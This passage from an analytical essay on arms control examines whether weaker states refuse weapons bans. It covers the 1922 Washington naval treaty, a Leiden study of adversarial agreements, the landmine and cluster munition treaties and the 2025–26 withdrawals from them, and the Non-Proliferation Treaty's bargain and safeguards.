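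Japan accepted 10:6 partly because the alternative looked worse. It was spending nearly a third of its national budget on the navy, and the United States could afford to build far more ships if the race continued. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, thought that Japan could not finance a war with the United States. A battleship race would widen the gap because it favored whichever country had more steel and money, so a cap protected Japan from falling further behind. American codebreakers were also reading the delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 10:6 if pressed, which presumably made Hughes less willing to offer 10:7.

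In return, Japan got an agreement that none of the three powers would build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. The freeze also covered several Japanese island groups, but not Japan's main islands, Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would have to sail more than 3,000 miles from Hawaii and fight without a major base nearby. It would arrive with fewer ships ready for battle than the 10:6 ratio suggested, so the freeze made up for some of what Japan had conceded.

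This compensation was more reliable than a promise of money. A naval base takes years to build and is hard to hide, so Japan would have had time to respond if the Americans had started one. This made the commitment problem smaller. The capital-ship limits also needed no inspections. That suited American officials who, as Coe and Vaynman found, feared that inspectors would teach Japan too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

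The limits on capital ships lasted almost fifteen years. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japan had military reasons for leaving. The United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, so the actual balance was more favorable to Japan than the official one. But in March 1934 Congress authorized the navy to build up to the limit. Aircraft and longer-range ships were also reducing the protection that distance provided. In talks that year, Japan demanded an equal upper limit for all three navies, but Britain and the United States refused.

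But the Americans had observed the freeze on fortifying Guam and the Philippines, so a broken promise by the stronger side does not explain why the bargain failed. Japan released them from the freeze by leaving. Politics inside Japan probably explains more of the decision. Many officers had resented the 10:6 ratio from the beginning. In 1930 the government accepted new limits on cruisers over the objections of the naval general staff, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, later that year. The treaty's opponents then forced many of its supporters out of senior navy posts. Japan had also seized Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations, which gave its leaders new reasons to prepare for war with the United States. It is hard to say whether a 10:7 ratio would have kept Japan in the treaty.

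### The Leiden study

These three cases are well known partly because they illustrate the argument neatly, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how often weaker states refuse. Lippert (2025), in the Leiden University study *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, examined a wider set of 29 agreements made between rivals from 1919 to 2015. Each limited at least one state's conventional forces, either in number or in a particular area. Lippert asked how often the stronger side accepted a loss of relative power.

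Seven of the 29 agreements changed the existing balance or front line, and the other 22 preserved it. No agreement made the stronger side the weaker one, though in three cases the stronger side gave up superiority for equality. Britain accepted equality with the United States at Washington. The Soviet Union gave up its lead in intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact gave up its lead in tanks and other heavy weapons in 1990. Lippert counts the Washington treaty among the seven because of Britain's concession, so its inclusion is not evidence about the terms Japan received.

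Lippert expected the stronger side to accept a loss of relative power if it was short of money and also saw either the wider world as stable or the balance with its rival as dangerously unstable. All three conditions were present in four agreements, and the stronger side lost relative power in each. The shortage of money appears to matter most. The stronger side lost relative power in five of the nine agreements where it was short of money, and in only two of the 20 where it was not.

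One of those two exceptions was the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935. It let Germany expand its navy to 35 percent of Britain's tonnage, from only about 14 percent at the time, although Britain was under no severe financial pressure. Lippert suggests that Britain hoped to improve relations and could count on France to deter Germany on land. Hitler renounced the agreement less than four years later. The other was the 2008 ceasefire in Georgia, under which Russia agreed to withdraw from territory it had just taken.

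The conditions predict less than they seem to. They correctly predicted the outcome of 23 of the 29 agreements, but always guessing that the stronger side would give up nothing would have been right for 22. Lippert also already knew how each agreement had turned out when judging from historical records whether each condition was present, which makes it easier to find a pattern. The seven concessions are also very different from one another, and include a buffer zone on the Finnish–Russian border and Britain's troop reductions in Northern Ireland after the 1998 Belfast agreement.

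A larger difficulty is that the study includes only agreements that states concluded. In most of them, weaker states accepted terms that kept them weaker, though some of these states, as in Vaynman's count, were defeated enemies. Lippert left out failed proposals because nobody can know what their final terms would have been. That is reasonable for a study of what agreements contain, but any estimate of how often weaker states refuse would need to include failed proposals such as Britain's attempt to abolish submarines.

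## Who refused the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and who left them?

Any state can join the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, so their membership lists show how almost every government responded to the same offer. This makes refusals easier to count than in the Leiden study, which left out failed proposals. The mine treaty has 162 members and the cluster munition treaty has 112. Most of these states are militarily weak, while the United States, Russia and China belong to neither treaty. This is the reverse of what the broad version of the hypothesis predicts. The main evidence in its favor is that five states bordering Russia, all much weaker than it, left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

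### What the treaties ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans its members from using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or catches a tripwire. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear mined land, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by the international campaign against these weapons. The treaty doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines or explosives that a soldier sets off by remote control, so a member can still mine a road against tanks.

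Armies often lay anti-vehicle mines to stop tanks, together with anti-personnel mines that make it dangerous for engineers to clear a path on foot. Attackers then bunch up in front of the minefield or use the few open routes, where the defender's artillery can hit them. The banned anti-personnel mines mostly delay the attacker, and the value of that delay depends on how much firepower the defender has.

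A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Common American artillery shells of this type release 72 or 88 of them. An army can hit infantry spread across a field with far fewer of these shells than it would need with ordinary ones, which helps most when shells are running short. But they work just as well for an attacker firing at trenches, and only an army with artillery, rockets or aircraft can deliver cluster munitions. They are therefore less clearly an equalizing technology than mines.

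The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans all use, production, transfer and stockpiling, and entered into force in 2010. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and must help victims (ICBL-CMC, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025). The convention exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each can find a single target and disable itself when it misses. Such weapons are expensive, so the exemption favors rich armies, much as a rule that allowed only self-destructing mines would.

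Both weapons keep killing people after a war because some of them stay in the ground. Landmines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). That was 10 percent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. About 84 percent of the victims were civilians. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, where many of the victims were returning home after the fall of the Assad government.

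Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and leftover submunitions caused 117. Most of this harm falls on the country where the fighting takes place, which is usually the weaker state when a stronger one invades. The weaker state therefore has a humanitarian reason to want a ban as well as a military reason to resist it.

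### The states that stayed out

The table lists the main reasons governments have offered for staying out of the mine treaty and shows whether each government joined the cluster munition treaty.

| State | Rival or threat it cites | Reason for refusing the mine ban | Cluster munition treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Great powers* | | | |
| United States | North Korea | Mines help to protect South Korea | Outside |
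| Russia | NATO | Its land borders are long and open | Outside |
| China | None by name | It has a right to defend long land borders | Outside |
| *States facing a feared neighbor* | | | |
| South Korea | North Korea | Seoul is only about 50 kilometers from the border | Outside |
| Pakistan | India | Its long border has few natural obstacles | Outside |
| Cuba | United States | It faces a hostile superpower | Joined in 2016 |
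| Finland (before 2012) | Russia | Reservists defend a long border, and substitutes cost more | Outside |

The American government helped start the movement for a mine ban but did not join the treaty. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that President Bill Clinton was an early champion of a treaty. At the final negotiations in Oslo in 1997, American delegates asked for an exception for Korea and a way to leave the treaty in wartime, but the other governments refused both.

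The United States has since behaved much like a member of the landmine treaty most of the time. Abramson counts one isolated use of anti-personnel mines, in Afghanistan in 2002, and no new production. This record suggests that US forces did not badly need mines outside Korea. In December 2025, however, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cancelled a 2022 policy restricting their use. American commanders are now allowed to use mines with a limited life anywhere.

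Russia has the world's largest stock of anti-personnel mines. *Legality and Reality*, a brief from the Estonian defense think tank ICDS, links this to the flat, open land in western Russia, the memory of the German invasion in 1941 and a military doctrine that favors wearing an enemy down over moving quickly. Russia is much stronger than Finland or Estonia but weaker than NATO as a whole, the rival its planners worry about, so by the definition used here it refuses the ban partly as a weaker state. That doesn't apply to the United States, which has no stronger rival.

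South Korea is also hard to classify as weaker or stronger. It is richer than North Korea, has better conventional weapons, and is allied with the United States, but the North has nuclear weapons and a larger army. South Korea mainly worries that a surprise attack could reach its capital before reinforcements arrived. So a state may want mines because it has little land to give up, whether or not it is weaker overall.

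Cuba and Pakistan fit the hypothesis better. Cuba says it can't give up mines while a superpower is hostile to it, and Pakistan says it needs them to guard its border with India. But in both cases the stronger rival also refused the ban. India is outside both treaties and sees China as a threat as well as Pakistan.

Cuba kept its landmines but joined the cluster munition treaty. The comparison is informative because the country and its rival were the same in both cases. Buried mines might slow American troops after a landing. Cuba would have more trouble using cluster munitions, since American aircraft would probably destroy many of its guns and planes early in a war. Cuba therefore kept the weapon that was more plausibly an equalizer. However, it joined the cluster munition treaty during a thaw in relations with Washington, so diplomacy may have influenced the timing.

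Finland gave up landmines but kept cluster munitions. In 2004 it decided to join the mine treaty later, which gave the army time to plan and pay for substitutes. When other governments signed the cluster munition ban in 2008, Finland stayed out, partly because it expected to use cluster munitions in place of some of the mines it was giving up. It joined the mine treaty in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines. The 15-year delay, the extra money for the army and the cluster munitions it still held partly explain why a government that believed it needed mines accepted the ban.

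Twelve states outside the mine treaty develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). They include Armenia, China, Cuba, India, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia, all of which have serious disputes with other states. For cluster munitions, having a domestic industry seems to matter more. Brazil has made and exported them and has no stronger hostile neighbor. It has joined the mine treaty but not the cluster munition treaty. Mines Action Canada reports that 18 countries make cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so, and that none has joined the treaty. Joining would require them to stop, so this doesn't prove that their factories caused the refusal.

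### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munition treaty. Its government argued that it had been wrong to give up a weapon Russia was using, and its exit took effect on March 6, 2025, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) reports that at least 47 countries condemned the decision. Lithuania had no cluster munitions when it left, so the immediate effect was to let it buy some.

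Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so Lithuania's withdrawal put it in the same position as its neighbors. Liang (2025) reports in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* that Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament on March 7, 2025 that Poland was considering withdrawing from the convention, but Poland was not a member.

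On March 18 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. Their statement said that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to use new weapons. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. The withdrawals followed in this order:

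- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice in June 2025 and left in December.
- Finland gave notice in July and left in January 2026.
- Poland gave notice in August and left in February 2026.

Abramson calls the five withdrawals the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to start making mines again. Membership fell from 164 to 162, because five states left and three joined (Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga).

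Other members criticized the withdrawals only mildly, expressing "regret" at their annual meeting in December 2025. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. None of those countries is near Russia. Canada, which led the campaign for the treaty and has troops in Latvia, said it regretted the exits but also blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If governments join bans partly to avoid condemnation, the mild response to the five withdrawals may make others less reluctant to leave.

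The Finnish case also complicates the idea that allies can make up for a lost weapon. Finland accepted the landmine ban while it was outside NATO and left it after joining the alliance in 2023, although NATO's protection should have made mines less necessary. But Liang notes that the United States had recently suggested it might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO members. The exits could therefore reflect fear of Russia, doubts about the United States, or both, and the order of events doesn't show which.

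### Article 20 and Ukraine

The mine treaty's rules on withdrawal help explain why the five did not wait. Article 20 lets a member leave by notifying the other members and the United Nations and giving a full explanation. The withdrawal takes effect six months later, but if the state is in an armed conflict then, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

A state that leaves the landmine ban remains bound for six months after giving notice, and if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Estonia gave notice in June 2025, so its withdrawal was due to take effect in late December. If Russia had attacked in October and the fighting had continued past that date, the ban would have applied to Estonia for the whole war, while Russia, which never joined, could have laid as many mines as it liked. A government therefore has to give notice at least six months before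 an invasion that it may not see coming. It also needs time to buy or make mines, and publicly deciding to leave gives its rival a reason to act sooner.

According to ICDS, the states that withdrew chose to leave while they still lawfully could, having seen that Ukraine had missed the chance. The rule against leaving during a war makes sense, because a treaty that members could leave on the day of an attack would restrain them mainly when they had no use for mines. But the rule also gives a worried member a reason to leave in peacetime that it would not have if it could wait and see. Any exit clause in an AI agreement would have to deal with this problem.

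Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005, when it held millions of Soviet-era mines. In November 2024 it was still promising to destroy the remaining 4.3 million, according to Liang. That month the United States announced it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, which the treaty barred Ukraine from accepting. The Biden administration called this a limited exception to its own policy against transferring them.

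In July 2025, Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, meaning that it would remain a member but stop applying the rules for a time. The treaty has no provision for suspension, so Ukraine relied on a general principle of international law set out in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under this principle, a state may be able to suspend a treaty if a fundamental change in circumstances, which it did not foresee, radically transforms what the treaty requires of it. The Ukrainian foreign ministry said that nobody could have foreseen Russia's aggression when Ukraine signed and ratified the treaty.

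ICDS finds the argument hard to sustain, since the treaty's purpose is to stop armies using these mines in war. War makes the obligation much harder to meet but does not turn it into a different one. The other members rejected the suspension at their December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, and declared that the treaty does not allow it. They consider Ukraine still bound. ICDS thinks another member might be able to sue Ukraine, though that member would first have to show that the treaty gives it the right to sue over mines that had not harmed it.

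Accounts differ on how much Ukraine has used the mines. ICDS describes intensive use, though on a smaller scale and with more selective placement than Russia's. UN News (2025), summarizing the campaigners' annual survey, mentions signs of new use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones, but says the extent is unclear. Ukraine is still good evidence of what a threatened state may do when a ban conflicts with its defense. It accepted the ban in peacetime, stayed in it for the first three years of the full-scale war, and then tried to escape it in a way the other members considered unlawful.

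### Cluster munitions in Ukraine and elsewhere

Ukraine had no such legal problem with cluster munitions because it had never joined that treaty. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers of them to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch. Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells. The Pentagon said it would send only shells with a failure rate of 2.35 percent or less. At that rate, a thousand shells with 72 submunitions each would leave up to about 1,700 unexploded ones on Ukrainian land. Ukraine's government accepted that risk while fighting to recover its own territory, which suggests that it valued the shells highly.

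Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that works with victims, has pointed out that the shipments reportedly went through Germany, which is a member of the ban. The treaty allows members to cooperate militarily with states that haven't joined, but governments and campaigners disagree about how far that permission extends. The transfers also show why an American refusal to join can matter to a weaker state, because a strong ally outside a treaty can supply a weapon that many European governments have destroyed.

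The record of use supports the earlier doubt about whether cluster munitions are equalizing. Mines Action Canada lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as recent users. Russia is stronger than Ukraine, and Thailand was stronger than Cambodia in their 2025 border conflict, while Ukraine and Iran faced stronger enemies. In the Thai–Cambodian dispute, Thailand also accused Cambodia of laying new anti-personnel mines, which both had promised by treaty not to use. Cambodia denied it. If the accusation is true, the weaker side chose the cheaper weapon despite the ban.

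No state is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred cluster munitions after joining the ban. Forty-two members have finished destroying their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions. This record is impressive, but it may reflect who joined more than how well the treaty restrains states in danger, because states that expected to need the weapon mostly stayed out. Ukraine's case under the mine treaty is a harder test of that restraint.

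Members of the cluster munition treaty met in Laos in September 2026 for its third review conference. They agreed on a new five-year plan, the Vientiane Capital Action Plan, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) relates a Cambodian official's report that the conference condemned any use by anyone under any circumstances. Neither decision binds the states that are using the weapon. Vanuatu had joined in March, which added a member but was not much of a test of the treaty's appeal, since the country has no army and no obvious enemy.

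### How useful are anti-personnel mines?

Whether the five withdrawals support the hypothesis depends partly on whether mines help the weaker side. Those who say they do often cite Russia's defenses in southern Ukraine. After Ukrainian forces retook more than 6,000 square kilometers in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions in the summer and autumn of 2022, General Sergei Surovikin took command of the Russian forces. He ordered a defensive line more than 800 kilometers long, with trenches, obstacles and dense minefields in several layers. When Ukraine attacked in the summer of 2023, the minefields slowed its troops and exposed them to Russian fire. ICDS credits the line with a significant role in stopping the offensive.

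This is good evidence that minefields help a defender who covers them with artillery and aircraft. It is much weaker evidence that the banned anti-personnel mines help, because the line also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. No one can know how much faster Ukraine would have advanced without the anti-personnel mines.

The example also undermines the assumption that mines favor the weaker state. Russia, the stronger side, used them to keep land it had taken by force. Mines help whoever is holding ground, so they narrow the gap in power when the weaker state is defending its border and widen it when that state is trying to take its territory back. A small state that expects to lose land in the first days of a war should therefore worry about its enemy's mines as well as value its own, although a treaty the enemy hasn't joined gives it no protection from them.

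The Baltic states hope to prevent that early loss. In 2024 they decided to build a defense line up to 50 kilometers deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus, using bunkers, anti-tank barriers and natural obstacles such as Lake Peipus. The plan includes anti-personnel mines, but the three governments intend to lay them only once fighting starts. Mines could also help keep open the Suwałki corridor, the strip of land between Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad that connects the Baltic states to Poland. Wet ground and forests already limit the routes an army can use there, so a defender would need fewer mines to block the rest.

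Delay is worth more to these states than to most because they have little territory to retreat into and are counting on allied troops to arrive. A few extra days could determine how much land they would have to recover later. ICDS also expects the public announcements to help deter an attack. They may, but only if Russia believes the mines would add to the effect of the barriers, artillery and anti-vehicle mines it already expected to face.

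The ICRC's study from the 1990s, by contrast, examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. It also stressed that a minefield needs constant observation and upkeep to be effective, which reduces the savings that make mines attractive to poor armies. These findings agree with Beach's view that the effects of anti-personnel mines were marginal, and with the Estonian general Herem's preference for anti-tank mines.

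Few individual weapons could decide a war, however, so it is more useful to compare a defense that has the banned mines with the same defense if the money were spent on something else. There is little evidence on that comparison. Anti-personnel mines probably add something to a well-defended barrier, mainly by making it slower to clear, but less than either the Surovikin Line or the politics of the withdrawals suggests. Remote-controlled explosives and drones can now do some of the same work, which further weakens the case for leaving the treaty.

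The five governments may still have acted reasonably. Since mines are cheap, even a small gain could justify buying them. If the governments overrated mines, they still acted on what they believed, so their withdrawals remain relevant to the hypothesis.

### Weakness or threat?

The mine treaty has 162 members, which rules out the broad hypothesis that military weakness alone causes refusal. The narrower hypothesis predicts that the weaker side of a rivalry will stay out more often than the stronger side. This table sorts a dozen well-known rivalries by their positions on the mine ban as of late 2026, listing the stronger side first where that is clear.

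| Who is in the mine treaty? | Rivalries |
|---|---|
| Neither side | United States–Cuba, India–Pakistan, China–India, South Korea–North Korea, Azerbaijan–Armenia |
| Both sides | Turkey–Greece, Ethiopia–Eritrea, Thailand–Cambodia |
| Only the weaker side | Russia–Ukraine, Israel–Lebanon, China–Japan |
| Only the stronger side | Turkey–Armenia |

The hypothesis predicts cases like those in the last row, which is nearly empty. Even its one case, Armenia, is doubtful, because Armenia's refusal has more to do with Azerbaijan, which is also outside the ban. Armenia has said that it won't join unless Azerbaijan does. The sample is small and hand-picked, so the exact numbers mean little, but rivals end up on the same side of the ban strikingly often. Greece and Turkey completed the paperwork to join on the same day in September 2003, so neither had to give up its mines while the other kept them.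 Such governments appear to care more about whether their rival is bound than about which of them is stronger.

The table partly reflects how the treaty works, however. The hypothesis assumes a rule that binds both rivals, but the Ottawa Convention binds only the states that join. Finland gave up its mines without getting any limit on Russia's. A weaker state that refuses the treaty may only be refusing to disarm alone, and might have joined if its rival had too. Refusals of the mine treaty are therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they appear.

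A rough count suggests that threat explains why states stay outside the mine treaty better than weakness does. About 30 states have never belonged to it, and around 20 of those have a serious dispute with another state. These 20 or so include Georgia, Iran, Israel, Syria and Vietnam as well as those in the table. Most members, including nearly all of Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Pacific islands, face no serious threat of invasion. Some outsiders don't fit the pattern, such as Micronesia, which has no army. The count also depends on which disputes are judged serious. Because the outsiders are concentrated in Asia and the Middle East and many have authoritarian governments, the effects of threat, region and type of government are hard to separate.

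The five withdrawals provide a better comparison because each state's geography and approximate power stayed the same. Estonia, for example, was far weaker than Russia both when it joined in 2004 and when it left in 2025. Weakness alone therefore can't explain why these states changed policy, but an invasion had come to seem more likely by the time they left.

A simple calculation shows how that could be enough. Suppose that membership is worth *b* to a state each year, because it avoids accidents and criticism and perhaps attracts money for clearing mines. If an enemy invaded, going without mines would cost the state *L*. With a yearly chance of invasion *p*, staying in makes sense as long as

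*p* × *L* < *b*.

If *L* is 100 and *b* is 2, the state stays when it puts the chance of invasion at 1 percent, because the expected loss of 1 is less than *b*. It leaves at 3 percent, although neither army has changed. Weakness may raise both the chance of an attack and the loss from lacking mines when one comes. But it has little effect on a state with no likely invader, which can join however weak it is.

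Article 20 raises *L*. If a state could leave the treaty on the day of an invasion and get mines within a week, *L* would be small and the state could reasonably stay until then. Because it can't, it has to consider how much it would lose by fighting the entire war without mines.

The benefits of joining a ban can change too. The United States paid more than any other country for humanitarian demining, even though it had joined neither treaty. Its freeze on foreign assistance in February 2025 disrupted clearance in several regions, and cuts in American funding closed the main long-term project for victims in Laos, according to Mines Action Canada. No treaty obliged the United States to keep paying. Heavily contaminated countries still have good reasons to ban these weapons, but they can't rely on outside money as compensation.

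Norway and Lebanon show that a threatening neighbor is not enough to make a state refuse the bans. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in both treaties. Its border is short and lies in the Arctic, where mines may matter less, and leaving would hurt its reputation more because it hosted the final negotiations on the mine ban. Lebanon joined the mine treaty soon after Israeli troops entered its territory in 2024, even though Israel is much stronger and belongs to neither treaty. But Lebanon has spent decades clearing mines and submunitions from earlier wars, and has learned how much they can harm the people living among them.

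## How did the nuclear treaty persuade most states to give up the bomb, and where did it fail?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. In late 2026 nine have them. The main agreement against their spread, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), has about 190 members, more than the mine ban. It requires weaker states to give up a weapon that would help them far more than mines do, while five powerful states keep theirs. Governments joined for very different reasons, and some had little choice, so the treaty's wide membership is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems.

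### Why the bomb is the strongest equalizer

A weak state with a few nuclear weapons doesn't have to match its enemy's army. Suppose a stronger state has an 80 percent chance of conquering a province worth 100, so its expected gain from invading is 80 before losses. If there is a 10 percent chance that one bomb will reach a city it values at 2,000, its expected loss is 200 and the invasion no longer makes sense. Even if more tanks made conquest certain, the expected gain would rise only to 100. North Korea's economy is perhaps a sixtieth the size of South Korea's, yet it can threaten American cities.

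Military planners have long seen the bomb as a substitute for larger armies. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons in Europe partly because it expected Soviet armies to outnumber NATO's, and matching their numbers would have cost more. Pakistan has reasoned similarly about India.

Nuclear weapons are better at deterring invasions than at winning wars, and they don't deter every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. They narrow the gap between strong and weak states only if the weaker side has them. Russia's arsenal has made NATO wary of sending troops to Ukraine, which widens the gap between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine would gain from a ban that disarmed both countries, but the NPT allows Russia to keep its weapons and forbids Ukraine from having any.

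### The unequal bargain

The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. All other members join as non-nuclear states.

| | The five recognized nuclear states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Keep them, but may not pass them on or help others make them | May not make or acquire them |
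| Disarmament | Promise to negotiate in good faith, with no deadline | Disarm from the start |
| Civil technology | Promise to share it | Have a right to it |
| Inspections | Accept only those they volunteer for | Accept them on all nuclear material |

Many non-nuclear states called these terms unfair. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* quotes Argentina calling the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". These states also wanted stronger security guarantees, but the treaty doesn't oblige anyone to defend a member that a nuclear state threatens. Outside the treaty, the five nuclear states have promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, but most of these promises have conditions.

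The non-nuclear states once had some leverage to make the nuclear states keep their side of the bargain. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely in return for new commitments, including a ban on nuclear tests and work toward a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments signed a test ban the following year, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than 80 percent since the 1980s, but all five nuclear states in the treaty still have theirs. Frustrated by this, many non-nuclear states negotiated a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons.

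A member can leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Unlike the mine ban, the NPT has no rule that keeps a state bound until a war ends.

### How safeguards work

Sharing civil nuclear technology creates a problem because much of it can also help a state make bombs. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, and enriching uranium to 5 percent takes most of the effort needed to reach 90 percent.

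The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna therefore runs a system of checks called safeguards.

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it.
2. Plant operators record what comes in, what goes out and what remains.
3. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits.
4. If material is missing or inspectors can't get in, the agency's board can find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council.

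The agency sets its inspection goals in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material a state would need for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For material that is almost ready to use in a weapon, inspectors aim to detect a diversion within about a month.

*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that can make such an agreement viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, early detection, and a response. The IAEA can provide the first two but cannot force a state to comply. The response depends on governments, and each of the five recognized nuclear states can veto Security Council action.

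Inspectors can also miss weapons work at sites a state hasn't declared. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and then ran a secret weapons program, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Until then, they had mainly visited sites that Iraq declared. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared sites at short notice, but states can choose whether to accept it.

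### What states gained by joining

*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* sorts scholars' many explanations for joining into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics.

Civil nuclear technology is the most obvious benefit tied to the treaty, but it can't explain why most members joined. Only about thirty countries have nuclear power stations. Many others get help with nuclear medicine or farming, which is useful but worth much less than a reliable means of preventing invasion.

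Assurance that neighbors wouldn't build bombs either probably mattered more. If two rivals both build bombs, each pays for a program and may end up less safe. Argentina and Brazil had each run a nuclear program that worried the other. They set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, and Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Like Greece and Turkey with landmines, neither had to accept limits while its rival remained free to build. The choice was even easier for a state with no serious enemy, since it gave up a weapon it didn't want and made its neighbors less likely to get one.

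Other states got protection from an ally. West Germany, Japan and South Korea faced stronger or nuclear-armed rivals, and the United States promised to defend them, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. This let them benefit from an equalizing technology without owning it. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Hal Brands asks how much of their restraint came from the promise and how much from the American troops stationed in such countries. Troops are harder to withdraw quietly than a promise is. Doubts about American protection now feed debates in South Korea and Japan about nuclear weapons, according to the European Leadership Network's *How opposing views on nuclear deterrence fracture the non-proliferation regime*.

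### What others did to those who resisted

The United States used pressure as well as promises, even on its friends. In the 1970s it made South Korea and Taiwan fear losing American support if they continued their weapons programs, and both stopped. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) describes more than seven decades of American efforts to persuade and coerce allies and adversaries, and argues that these efforts are becoming less effective. Israel went further and bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

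Pressure also works through trade. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, attributes the spread of the bomb to dealings among suppliers, buyers and the powers that try to stop them. When suppliers compete, a buyer refused by one can turn to another. The United States and the Soviet Union prevented this for much of the Cold War, but Gheorghe thinks the conditions that let them do so may be eroding.

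The superpowers cooperated on the NPT even though they were enemies. One theory is that the treaty was a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly, and another is that it was a cartel through which the superpowers protected their own advantage. Coe and Vaynman combine the two in an earlier paper (2015). In their account, most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied voluntarily, but a few wanted the bomb anyway, so the superpowers coerced them. Each superpower needed the other's help, partly to share the burden and partly because it didn't want to restrain its own allies while its rival took advantage.

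Suppose the superpowers together would spend up to 50 units of effort to prevent the bomb's spread, and coercing one unwilling state takes 5. If six states resist, coercing them all takes 30, so the treaty is worth enforcing. If thirty resist, it takes 150, and the superpowers would do better to give up. Enforcement is therefore worthwhile only when most states comply willingly, and some of those states comply only because they expect the superpowers to stop their neighbors from getting the bomb.

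Coe and Vaynman tested the theory with records of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the superpowers began to collude after seeing how difficult their newly nuclear allies, France and China, had become. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this explanation in Maddux and Macdonald's forum. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear West Germany, and to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which made both powers want stability. In both explanations, many weaker states faced pressure from both sides of the Cold War.

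### Does membership restrain anyone?

As with the cluster munition ban, a good record among members may partly reflect who chose to join. Costa Rica probably wouldn't have built a bomb even without the NPT. Another government might want one, join under pressure, and then find that inspections make a secret program too risky. A list of members without bombs doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

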